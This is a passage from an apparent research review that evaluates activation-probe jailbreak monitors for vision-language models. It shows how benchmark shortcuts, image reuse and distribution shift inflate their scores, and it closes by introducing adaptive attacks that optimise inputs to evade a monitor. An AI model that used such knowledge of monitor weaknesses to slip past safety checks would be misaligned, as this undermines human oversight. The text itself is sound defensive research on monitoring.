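| GradSafe | LLaVA | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |

The researchers argued that testing on one harmless dataset and a few attack collections may not capture the complexity of real use, and that LLaVA's hidden states contain information that distinguishes safe from unsafe inputs very well.

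The trial supports the first conclusion much better than the second. A detector trained only on MM-Vet v2 can measure only how much a request differs from MM-Vet v2. Every request in this test that differed from MM-Vet v2 was an attack, so the test could not distinguish recognising harm from recognising unfamiliarity. The FLAVA result fits this explanation well. FLAVA is a model for general understanding of images and text and was not trained to refuse requests, yet its score was only 0.017 lower.

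A harder test in the same paper gives some support to the second conclusion. It mixed several harmless and harmful datasets and held back one type of attack from training. A logistic regression on FLAVA's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.617, while the best version of RCS reached 0.986 on LLaVA's hidden states. LLaVA's states may contain useful information that FLAVA's embeddings lack. But the two detectors used different classifiers. A third detector, which used CLIP's vectors and the RCS idea of comparing harmless and harmful examples, reached 0.915, so much of the gap between FLAVA and LLaVA could come from the classifier.

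HiddenDetect scores 0.577 on FigStep, which is close to guessing. It measures only how far the model moves towards refusal words, so differences between datasets that don't affect refusal don't raise its score. A developer choosing a monitor from this table would pick a measure of unfamiliarity over one that has at least some connection to safety. HiddenDetect still isn't a good detector of FigStep attacks. Its score also seems to depend heavily on the set-up, since Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.846 for it on FigStep requests drawn in images.

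### Labels that follow the photograph

Situational-safety benchmarks look like a better test because the safety of their requests depends on the circumstances. In the spoiled-dish example, the harm arises only when the photograph and question are combined. A monitor that used only the photograph would also flag a request to describe the dish, and one that used only the question couldn't tell fresh food from spoiled. A benchmark can expose these failures only if it contains all the relevant combinations of image and question.

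Zhang and colleagues audited five public benchmarks to see whether a detector could predict the labels from the image alone. They began without any vision-language model, fitting a linear classifier to simple colour statistics from a grid laid over each picture:

| Benchmark | Records | Distinct images | AUROC from pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 1,200 | 578 | 0.586 |
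| MOSSBench (one part) | 76 | 76 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 1.000 |

On the last three, colour statistics alone separated the labels well or perfectly, though the MOSSBench figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 76 images. Many VLGuard images appear with both harmless and harmful requests. In the same audit, a lookup table containing every image's labels reached an AUROC of only 0.721, and no classifier that uses only pixels could do better on those labels. VLGuard's 0.989 therefore probably measures how well colours separate safe from unsafe images, not safe from unsafe requests.

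Colour statistics did little better than guessing on VSCBench and MSSBench, so Zhang and colleagues tried probes on the models' image tokens, which contain no information about a request that comes after the image. The probes still reached AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899 on images outside the training set, across both benchmarks and two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

This is possible because of how these benchmarks assign labels. Each MSSBench case has a safe image, an unsafe image and two requests that express the same intention in different words. The label depends on which image accompanies the request. VSCBench also pairs one request with safe and unsafe images. Such benchmarks test whether an image makes a fixed request dangerous, but not whether a different request would make the same image harmless.

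Zhang and colleagues put a number on this with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known:

$$\hat H(Y \mid I) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of records with image $i$, $N$ is the total number of records, and $p_i$ is the share of image $i$'s records labelled harmful. An image that appears with one harmful and one harmless request has $p_i = 0.5$ and an uncertainty of 1 bit. If all its requests have the same label, the uncertainty is 0.

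Both benchmarks score 0 bits, but the result is more informative for MSSBench. All 578 of its images appear with several different requests, and each image keeps the same label across them. In VSCBench, only 29 images appear with more than one request, and an image that appears only once automatically counts as 0.

If the label doesn't depend on the request, a probe should do just as well without it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by replacing each request with a neutral placeholder and training new probes on the final prompt token. They compared 16 combinations of model, benchmark and layer on unseen images. In 12 of them, the real request did not help or made the probe worse. In the other four, it raised the AUROC by less than 0.02.

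Yet probes trained with the real requests reacted strongly when the request changed. In a separate check on the same benchmarks, replacing or swapping the requests reversed between 6.3% and 32.2% of the verdicts, although the correct labels stayed the same. These reversals show that the hidden state moved far enough along the probe's direction to cross the threshold, but they don't prove that the monitor understands the request.

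### A picture's size can predict its label

The colour check missed a simpler cue in MSSBench, image size. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, point out that the safe photographs in its chat section come from COCO, while the benchmark's creators collected the unsafe ones from the web. The unsafe images tend to be larger. Labelling an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is correct in 82.3% of the 1,200 cases.

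Barrios and Barrios asked seven commercial models to label the same cases. Only Claude Opus 5.5, with 88.4%, clearly beat the rule, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 74.2%. An accuracy of 80% on this benchmark doesn't by itself show good judgement, because the rule scores slightly higher by measurement alone.

The models don't seem to have used image size as a shortcut. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs of safe and unsafe images with matching sizes, on which the size rule is right only half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 92.0% on these pairs and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%. When they padded all the images to the same dimensions and retested four small open models, the AUROC of the best two fell by only 0.013 and 0.006.

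This offers only limited reassurance about activation monitors. Barrios and Barrios scored the open models by the probabilities they gave to the answers "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", without training anything on the benchmark's labels. A probe is trained on those labels, so it can pick up any trace of the image's size or source in the hidden states.

On VSCBench, Barrios and Barrios found no such cue. Image size gave at most 51.3% accuracy, and a classifier that also used details such as file format and compression reached 53.2%. The high scores of Zhang and colleagues' image-token probes on VSCBench may therefore reflect visible danger in the photographs. A probe that detects visible danger would have learned something about harm, but it would raise a false alarm when a user asks the model to describe a dangerous scene.

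Benchmark accuracy can also make a model look worse at recognising danger than it is. In one of Barrios and Barrios' examples, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. One photograph shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows what someone standing on the track would see. Qwen3.5-2B gave "UNSAFE" a probability of 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track. It correctly gave the more dangerous scene the higher probability, but labelled both safe because neither probability exceeded 50%.

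The same thing happened throughout the chat section. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of 600 pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. The best single threshold would have raised its overall accuracy from 69.8% to 79.0%, so the wrong threshold explains only part of the problem.

The model's ordinary answers contained even less of this information. Barrios and Barrios gave Qwen3.5-2B 150 pairs of scenes without any safety instruction and had three other models judge whether each answer mentioned a risk. The answers mentioned one for 55.3% of the unsafe scenes and 45.3% of the safe ones, although the model's scores ranked 92.0% of the pairs correctly. A monitor that uses such scores could therefore warn about scenes where the model's answer doesn't. However, a correct ranking shows only that something about the picture raised the score, not that the model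 identified the track as the danger.

### When training and test share photographs

Researchers normally test a probe on examples it didn't see in training. When a benchmark reuses photographs, it matters a great deal how they define an unseen example. Zhang and colleagues first split MSSBench by the wording of the request, so that no request appeared in both training and test. But the same photograph could appear in both with different requests, which affected 702 of the 1,200 records.

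They then divided the data by image instead. Both times, they set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% on separate harmless examples. These are the results for probes on the image tokens:

| Model | Division of the data | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | By request | 0.982 | 88.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | By image | 0.899 | 29.9% | 2.2% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | By request | 0.983 | 88.9% | 2.6% |
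| SmolVLM2-2.2B | By image | 0.884 | 40.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-VL's probe caught almost nine in ten harmful cases with shared photographs, but three in ten with new ones. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.982 to 0.899, so a reader who saw only the AUROC could easily miss how much worse the monitor performed at a usable threshold.

A probe can exploit the overlap by memorising photographs, since an MSSBench image always has the same label. This doesn't require a model, because nearly every MSSBench file has a different size in bytes that can identify the image. In a related test that divided the data by request pairs, a lookup table of file sizes recovered every label.

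The overlap also changed which of two monitors had the higher recall. Zhang and colleagues compared their probe with one that needs more computation because it reads a second pass through Qwen3-VL, in which a safety instruction accompanies the request. Their probe had the higher recall when the data were split by request (88.0% against 76.1%), but the second-pass probe did better on unseen images (55.8% against 29.9%).

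### One photograph with two opposite requests

One way to stop a detector from relying on the image is to pair each photograph with both a harmless request and a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues found 198 photographs in MOSSBench that could be paired this way. A probe that receives only the photograph gives both requests the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Probes on the final prompt token, which can draw on both the picture and the text, reached 0.939 on Qwen3-VL and 0.907 on SmolVLM2. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the user's intention. To test whether the probes combined this information with the picture, Zhang and colleagues replaced every photograph with a plain grey image of the same size and trained new probes. These reached 0.965 and 0.936, slightly higher than the probes that had access to the photographs.

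The words alone therefore separated the two groups, and obvious danger words explain little of this. When Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing any of 80 such words, the probes without photographs still scored 0.976 and 0.973 on the remaining 133 pairs. Harmful and harmless requests also differed in sentence structure and in what they referred to. A monitor could get a near-perfect score on these pairs and still be unable to tell fresh food from spoiled.

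Pairs of this kind can also produce misleadingly low scores. If the training set includes a photograph with its harmful request and the test set includes the same photograph with its harmless request, a probe that has memorised the photograph will classify the harmless request as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs by request, image-only probes on Qwen3-VL had AUROCs of 0.11 to 0.29, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. To avoid this, both members of a pair must be in the same set.

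Barrios and Barrios found the same problem in HoliSafe. They used the cases in which the image and the request are harmless separately, so any harm comes from the combination. These cases come in pairs that share an image and differ only in the request. When the image was removed, the best of 14 open models still reached an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of the models did better than they had with the image. A high HoliSafe score is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses the image.

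The models performed poorly when the text of the request gave no clue to the answer. Barrios and Barrios isolated 150 pairs with identical requests from another section of MSSBench, made up of simulated household scenes for robots. On these pairs, the AUROC of the 14 models ranged from 0.465 to 0.598. The same models did much better on real photographs with shared requests, so the simulated pictures may partly explain the low scores.

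### A test that neither input can solve alone

To rule out both kinds of shortcut, Zhang and colleagues combined two scenes with two requests. Applied to the dish, the four combinations look like this:

| | "Describe this picture." | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh dish | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled dish | Harmless | Harmful |

A detector passes if it gives the harmful combination the highest of the four scores. A detector that receives only the photograph gives both combinations with the spoiled dish the same score. At best, the two tie for first place, and breaking the tie at random puts the harmful one first half the time. If the detector receives only the text, the two combinations with the serving question tie in the same way. A detector that uses only one input therefore passes in at most 50% of groups on average.

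AUROC is less suitable for this test. A perfect detector of spoiled food would score the harmful combination above both combinations with fresh food and level with the request to describe the spoiled dish. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

This would look respectable in most published comparisons, although the detector ignores the request completely.

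Zhang and colleagues built 600 such groups from 300 MSSBench cases. MSSBench supplied the safe and hazardous scenes and the requests to act. For the harmless observation requests, they drew on eight fixed sentences asking for a description of the picture. They kept all cases that shared a photograph on the same side of the split. The table gives the share of test groups in which each linear probe ranked the harmful combination first:

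| Information available to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| Text only | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Image and text, encoded separately | 93.0% | 85.9% |
| Image and text, encoded together | 95.8% | 93.0% |

All these probes read the second of four sampled layers, which is layer 11 in Qwen3-VL and layer 7 in SmolVLM2. The probes given only the photograph or only the request scored at or below 50%. The scores of 95.8% and 93.0% therefore show that the hidden states at the final prompt token contain usable information from both inputs, which the public benchmark scores can't establish.

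High benchmark scores don't prove that the model worked out how the request and the scene relate. For the "encoded separately" row, Zhang and colleagues ran the model once with the image but no request, and once with the request but a grey image. They then trained a probe on the two hidden states joined end to end. The model never processed the image and the request together, yet the probe succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups.

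If a hazardous scene and a request to act each add one point, the four combinations of scene and request score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the harmful one always ranks highest. A linear probe on the joined states can compute this sum without connecting the particular request to the particular scene.

Encoding the inputs together rather than separately added 2.8 percentage points on Qwen3-VL and 7.1 on SmolVLM2. This gain might come from the model relating the two inputs. On Qwen3-VL, however, the result for separate encoding is within the uncertainty of the joint result, so the gain may not be real.

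Some harmful combinations can't be detected by adding points for each part. For heating food, a metal pan is safe on a gas hob but dangerous in a microwave, and a plastic bowl is the other way round. If the pan gets $a$ points, the bowl $b$, the hob $c$ and the microwave $d$, the dangerous combinations score $a + d$ and $b + c$, and the safe ones score $a + c$ and $b + d$. Both pairs of scores add up to $a + b + c + d$, so no threshold can have both dangerous combinations above it and both safe ones below. A monitor would need a hidden state in which the model had already related the object to the appliance. The four-way test contains no groups of four combinations like this, so it can't show whether these models produce such a state.

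Even the successful probes may not have recognised danger. There were only eight observation sentences, so a probe could learn those and classify everything else as a request to act. Consistent with this, the probes reached AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.986 when only the request differed, but 0.958 and 0.937 when only the scene differed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test new sentences.

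The scenes may also offer a shortcut. They come from MSSBench, whose safe and unsafe photographs have different sources, and Barrios and Barrios warn that a difference in style may remain even after the images are matched for size. A probe could then succeed by adding two cues together: the photograph looks like a web image, and the text isn't one of the eight sentences. It would use both inputs, as the test requires, without representing the hazard. I think a version with varied observation requests and photographs from a single source would provide much stronger evidence.

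The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. At the last sampled layer, the probe on jointly encoded inputs ranked the harmful combination first in 83.1% of groups on Qwen3-VL but only 55.6% on SmolVLM2. The necessary information was apparently present in SmolVLM2's middle layers, but a linear probe could hardly recover it from the final token at the last sampled layer. On SmolVLM2, a monitor that read only that layer would have done little better than one that ignored the photograph or the request.

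### The published monitors have not taken this test

Zhang and colleagues also checked the published evaluations of HiddenDetect, the safety-heads detector and LoD. None included results on pairs with the same image and opposite requests, or on four-way groups. Only LoD's included results for a threshold that kept false positives to 5% or less. Zhang and colleagues didn't run these monitors on their own test, so their work doesn't show whether the monitors would pass it.

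How much that matters depends on what the monitor is used for. These monitors are meant to detect jailbreaks, and many jailbreaks leave clear signs in the image or the text alone. A detector of FigStep pictures, for instance, can be useful even if it ignores the typed text. But its score is not a good reason to use it for requests like the one about the spoiled dish, or for attacks that split a harmful request between image and text.

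A developer can check with fairly little effort whether a benchmark tests such combinations by retraining the monitor twice, once with every image replaced by a grey one and once with every request replaced by a neutral sentence. If either version scores almost as well as the original, one input is enough to predict the labels. Even if both versions score much worse, the harmful and harmless examples could still come from different sources, so the developer should also add harmless examples from the collections that supplied the harmful ones.

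## Do the monitors work on attacks and harmless inputs they were not trained on?

A monitor that does well on a carefully built benchmark will still receive requests unlike its training data once it is in use. This difference, called distribution shift, can make the monitor miss unfamiliar attacks or flag unfamiliar harmless requests. Each kind of error needs its own test, because a monitor that flagged everything unusual would catch most new attacks but also block many ordinary users. Almost all the tests described here used open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

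### Medical images that look like attacks

JailDAM, the detector that learns only from harmless examples and uses CLIP's vectors, shows how severe the second kind of error can be. The RCS paper, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, trained JailDAM on 80% of the ordinary picture questions in MM-Vet and tested it on the other 20% and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Without retraining the detector, it then added two unfamiliar harmless datasets to the test, VQA-RAD (questions about medical images) and Alpaca (instructions without images).

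| Harmless test data | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.9126 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MM-Vet, VQA-RAD and Alpaca | 0.7057 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. JailDAM's precision fell from 19 correct alarms for every false one to about four correct alarms for every three false ones. Part of that fall came from the larger number of harmless requests in the new test, which gave the detector more chances to raise false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless requests, so its fall is better evidence that the new requests were harder to tell from attacks.

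JailDAM scores each request by an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the request's features. The average error was 0.099 for the familiar harmless questions, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. A threshold low enough to catch most attacks would therefore also flag most of the medical questions, and with a higher threshold, the monitor would stop flagging the attacks before it stopped flagging the medical questions.

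A one-class detector only estimates how well a request fits the harmless examples it was trained on. A request may fit poorly because it is an attack or because it contains a harmless kind of image missing from the training set, such as an X-ray. Training on more harmless data would reduce these false alarms, but developers can't anticipate everything users will send.

Reconstruction error isn't a reliable measure of how unfamiliar an input is. The text-only Alpaca instructions got low scores, although the autoencoder had learned only from questions with images. These instructions are simple, and simple inputs can be easy to reconstruct even when they are new. An attack with simple features might get past the monitor for the same reason.

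The RCS researchers also built a version of JailDAM with a second autoencoder, trained on harmful examples, and used the difference between the two autoencoders' errors as the score. On a larger mixed test, this raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. At the thresholds they used, the harmful examples mostly helped JailDAM catch more attacks. Recall rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, while the false-positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%.

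### The choice of harmless training examples

Harmful training examples don't prevent false alarms if the harmless ones are too narrow. Gan and colleagues trained their detector, JDJN, on attacks from JailBreakV and one of three harmless datasets: MM-Vet, the multiple-choice picture questions of MM-Bench, or ordinary prompts without images. They then measured false positives on all three and on two sets of requests for agents that operate computers and phones. These are the false-positive rates on LLaVA:

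| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | ScreenSpot | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

Every version of the detector had a false-positive rate of zero on the kind of harmless data it had learned from, so a developer who tested only on such data would have seen no difference between them. But on MiniGPT-4, the version trained on MM-Bench flagged 86.5% of the text prompts. MM-Bench requires answers of A, B, C or D, and Gan and colleagues suspect that the detector learned to treat this format as a sign of safety.

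JDJN's good results with MM-Vet also depend on its selection of JailNeurons, the few entries of the hidden state that matter most for a jailbreak. When Gan and colleagues trained the same classifier on all the entries, it still flagged no MM-Vet questions but flagged 44.2% of the text prompts. When they selected entries by principal component analysis, it flagged 62.6% of them. Irrelevant entries apparently made the classifier much worse, but only on unfamiliar data.

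The low false-positive rates may be somewhat optimistic, because Gan and colleagues used the settings for LLaVA and Janus-Pro that did best on these same test datasets, and an operator can't tune settings on requests that haven't arrived yet. One setting is the cutoff above which an entry counts as a JailNeuron, which they set to 0.4 for LLaVA and 0.2 for Janus-Pro. With the LLaVA cutoff, Janus-Pro's false-positive rate on text prompts would have been 15.3% instead of 4.4%, and its recall on an unfamiliar pixel attack would have been 61.9% instead of 85.3%.

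Many of JDJN's remaining errors are false alarms on harmless requests about grim subjects. JDJN sometimes flagged a request to list the key events of the Second World War, and its false-positive rate was higher on XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Gan and colleagues regard these benchmarks as a stress test rather than as typical of everyday use. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but a history teacher or a nurse may send such requests every day.

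### LoD's near-perfect scores

LoD's last stage is also a one-class detector, but it flags unusual harm probabilities rather than unusual pictures. In the main test by Liang and colleagues, LoD's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on all five unfamiliar attacks.

The harmless side of that test was 400 questions from SEED-Bench, a general collection of questions about images. LoD had learned what harmless requests look like from GQA, another general collection of that kind, although with generated pictures. An appendix repeats the test with 400 questions from MM-Vet v2, which demand several skills at once. The table gives the average AUROC over the five attacks, with HiddenDetect for comparison:

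| Model | LoD, SEED-Bench | LoD, MM-Vet v2 | HiddenDetect, SEED-Bench | HiddenDetect, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9999 | 0.980 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.982 | 0.676 | 0.816 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.820 |

LoD's scores remain high with the harder questions, though its worst result, for the encoded MML attack on CogVLM, drops to 0.891. Both tests use the same attacks, so the changes must come from the harmless questions. These changed HiddenDetect's average by as much as 0.14, and on Qwen2.5-VL the harder questions raised it. A published AUROC therefore depends on both the attack dataset and the harmless dataset, and changing the harmless one can change how detectors rank.

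The effect on false alarms is larger than the AUROC suggests. To set a practical threshold, Liang and colleagues ran LoD on about 200 harmless questions from a further collection, MOAT, and took the 90th percentile of the scores:

| Model | Threshold | Average score, SEED-Bench | Average score, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.106 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.080 |

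With these thresholds, LoD caught every attack, and its published results imply that it flagged only 1% to 3% of the SEED-Bench questions. But the average score for MM-Vet v2 questions is above the threshold on all three models. A few very high scores can raise an average, so LoD may flag only a minority of these questions. The averages and the spread of the scores imply that it would flag at least 5% of them on LLaVA and at least 13% on CogVLM, and the true shares are probably much higher.

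On LLaVA, a higher threshold would solve much of the problem. All examples of four of the five attacks scored above 0.20, so raising the threshold to 0.20 would lose only some recall on JOOD, the attack that transforms images. There is less room to raise the threshold on CogVLM, where MML attacks scored between 0.19 and 0.26. The AUROC of 0.891 implies that about one in nine MM-Vet v2 questions scored higher than a typical MML attack.

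LoD's result is still among the stronger ones in this field, because it was trained without any jailbreaks and separated five kinds of jailbreak from difficult harmless questions with an average AUROC of 0.97 or more. Its score of 0.9999 came from tests with easy harmless questions, so developers can expect the lower figures at best.

### Attacks from an unfamiliar family

LoD never trains on jailbreaks, so every attack is new to it. RCS does train on them, and its developers had to hold some back for a fair test. They trained on 2,000 requests and tested on 1,900 others, with these numbers from each dataset:

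| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Alpaca (500), OpenAssistant (282), MM-Vet (218) | JailBreakV without FigStep (550), AdvBench (300), DAN (150) |
| Test | VizWiz (450), FigTxt (300), XSTest (250) | FigTxt (350), XSTest (200), pixel changes (200), FigStep from JailBreakV (150) |

JailBreakV contains three families of attack. RCS learned from two of them, and the test used only the third, FigStep's harmful words drawn in images. The pixel attacks were new to it as well, and so was every harmless dataset in the test. This makes the test much harder than the one on which JailDAM had done well, but it combines unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar harmless requests in one AUROC. The recall and false-positive rates separate them again. For the two versions of RCS, MCD and KCD, the table gives averages over 20 runs at the layer with the best AUROC:

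| Model | Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HiddenDetect | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| | KCD | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | HiddenDetect | 0.759 | 68.7% | 57.1% |
| | KCD | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% |
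| | MCD | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

RCS handled the unfamiliar attacks well. On LLaVA, MCD had a recall of 97.2%, missing about 25 of the 900 harmful test requests on average. FigStep images made up 150 of those requests, so even if every miss had been a FigStep image, MCD would have caught about 125 of the 150.

MCD did less well on the unfamiliar harmless requests, flagging about one in four on Qwen2.5-VL at each of the three layers tested. The RCS researchers had set the thresholds on held-out training data to balance recall against false alarms. They point out that an operator could choose a stricter threshold with a false-positive rate below 1%, and they expect recall to stay high because the AUROC is close to 0.99.

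A monitor with an AUROC of 0.986 can still miss every attack at a strict threshold. Suppose 1.4% of harmless requests score above every attack and the rest score below every attack. The AUROC is then 0.986, but a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless requests catches no attacks. Real scores are unlikely to be distributed this badly, but recall at a strict threshold still has to be measured. The operator would also have to set the threshold on harmless requests like those the service receives, since a threshold set on training data produced these false alarms.

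The variety of attacks in a detector's training set also affects how well it catches new ones. Gan and colleagues trained one version of JDJN on JailBreakV and another on FigStep alone, both with MM-Vet as the harmless data. They tested both on JAMLLM, an attack that changes pixels and appears in neither training set. With false positives limited to 5%, the JailBreakV version caught 94.2% of these attacks on LLaVA, and the FigStep version caught 52.4%. On Janus-Pro, the figures were 85.3% and 77.6%.

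The JailBreakV version also caught every FigStep attack, but this is weak evidence of generalisation because some of JailBreakV's samples come from FigStep. On LLaVA, 96% of the JailNeurons found with FigStep were also found with JailBreakV, compared with 48% of those found with JAMLLM.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also begin with innocent questions and move towards a harmful request over several turns. The RCS researchers tested MCD and KCD on 100 such conversations from the SafeMTData collection. Both detectors failed on LLaVA when the training set contained no examples of this kind. Adding 5 to 10 examples improved detection sharply, and precision on the original datasets remained reliable.

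This is a large gain from very little data, and it isn't obvious why KCD benefits. KCD measures the distance to the 50th nearest harmful example, so 10 new examples are too few to make that distance small on their own. The improvement probably comes from retraining the small network that compresses the hidden states, which can learn to place such conversations near the other harmful requests. MCD can adapt more directly because it represents each dataset separately and can treat the new examples as a separate dataset.

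The result is encouraging for an operator who discovers a new attack and can label a few cases. But the labeled examples and the test conversations both came from SafeMTData, and RCS trains its network to tell collections apart. The retrained detectors may therefore have learned to recognize the style of SafeMTData rather than a gradual approach to harm. Testing them on multi-turn attacks from another source and on harmless conversations of similar length would show which they learned.

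### A probe that moves to another benchmark

Zhang and colleagues report the least favourable results. They trained linear probes on one of two situational-safety benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, and tested them on the other. They did this in both directions at four layers each of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, for a total of 16 transfers. Each probe kept the threshold that had limited false positives to 5% on its original benchmark.

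Probes that moved from VSCBench to MSSBench flagged between 1.7% and 13.6% of harmless requests. In the other direction, they flagged between 55.0% and 79.5%. There are two possible explanations for a failure like this, and they call for different repairs. A small invented example shows the difference. A probe with a threshold of 0.4 gives these scores:

| Source of the requests | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC |
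|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.0 |
| New benchmark A | 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New benchmark B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 |

Benchmark A shows threshold shift. Every score has risen by 0.5, so the probe flags all eight requests. The harmful requests still score highest, so raising the threshold to 0.9 restores a perfect result. The operator can find the right threshold using only some harmless requests from the new source.

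Benchmark B shows ranking collapse. The old threshold flags two of the four harmful requests and two of the four harmless ones. To avoid all false alarms, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.8, where the probe would catch only one of the four harmful requests. To catch all four, the probe would have to flag every harmless request too. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so the only remedy is a probe with different weights.

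Zhang and colleagues' probes had both problems. Setting a new threshold on harmless requests from the new benchmark brought the false-positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 cases. This is partly expected, because they measured the rate on the same requests they used to set the threshold. The ranking remained poor, with an AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.53 to 0.67 on Qwen3-VL and 0.48 to 0.56 on SmolVLM2.

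With the new thresholds, recall averaged over the four layers was between 6.4% and 14.4%. Flagging requests at random would have given about 5%. Even when Zhang and colleagues used the test labels to choose the threshold, which no operator could do, recall rose to at most 14.8%.

They compare these figures with a recall of 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark itself. That comparison exaggerates the loss, because it uses the data split in which the training and test sets share photographs. On unseen photographs, probes trained and tested on the same benchmark caught 29.9% to 41.3% of harmful requests. The transferred probes still did much worse, but even the probes trained on the benchmark missed most harmful requests.

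An operator could easily overlook this failure. They would notice within minutes if a monitor suddenly flagged 70% of harmless requests. But the probes transferred from VSCBench to MSSBench had mostly acceptable false-positive rates, and the number of alarms would not have shown that they were missing most of the harmful inputs. To detect this, the operator would need labelled harmful examples from the new source.

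Zhang and colleagues' second-pass probes also transferred poorly, even with a safety instruction, catching between 6.5% and 30.8% of harmful cases on the other benchmark.

### Why some monitors transfer and others don't

Both versions of RCS kept an AUROC of at least 0.93 on attacks and harmless requests from new datasets, while Zhang and colleagues' probes fell almost to chance. The two tests had no models in common, so differences between models could contribute to the gap, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested, probes did much better when they were trained and tested on the same benchmark, even on unseen photographs. The hidden states therefore contained a usable signal for each benchmark, but a probe trained on one benchmark did not detect the signal for the other.

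The kind of harm is a more likely reason. Jailbreaks from different families often contain the same sort of request, such as instructions for a crime, in a different disguise. If the model represents that request, a monitor trained on one disguise may be able to detect it in another. In a situational benchmark, "unsafe" covers cases as different as spoiled food and a person standing on railway tracks, which may share little that a single direction can capture. A probe may also have partly learned to distinguish the sources of MSSBench's safe and unsafe photographs, which would not help it on VSCBench.

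The tests also differ in how varied the monitor's training data was. RCS was trained on six datasets with and without images, while each of Zhang and colleagues' probes was trained on one benchmark. JDJN's results suggest that this matters a lot, since its recall on the same unfamiliar attack ranged from 52.4% to 94.2% depending on which attacks it was trained on. Training on several situational benchmarks might narrow the gap, but adding datasets doesn't help if each is labeled using different criteria.

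Some of RCS's advantage may also come from how it was tested. Most of the harmless test requests come from different datasets than the harmful ones, so cues other than harm could have helped to separate them. Only XSTest and FigTxt supply both kinds. Separate results for these two datasets would show how well RCS performs when the source of a request doesn't indicate whether it is harmful.

Training RCS and a linear probe on the same set of situational benchmarks, then testing both on a held-out benchmark, would test these explanations against each other. If both did well, the poor transfer between VSCBench and MSSBench would mostly reflect a lack of variety in training. If only RCS did well, its learned compression would explain the transfer. If both failed, developers would have to collect labelled examples from every new setting where they want the monitor to catch situational harm.

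## What happens when the attacker aims at the monitor itself?

An attacker who knows about a monitor can try to get past it by changing an input repeatedly until the model gives a harmful answer and the monitor doesn't flag it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A monitor that does well on unfamiliar attacks may still fail against an adaptive one, because the adaptive attacker searches for inputs that the monitor gets wrong.

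### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has neither the model's parameters nor the monitor can write requests by hand or reuse published attacks, and keep the ones that work. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also optimise pixels to make a harmful answer more likely. One who has both the parameters and the monitor can optimise for a harmful answer and a low alarm score at the same time.

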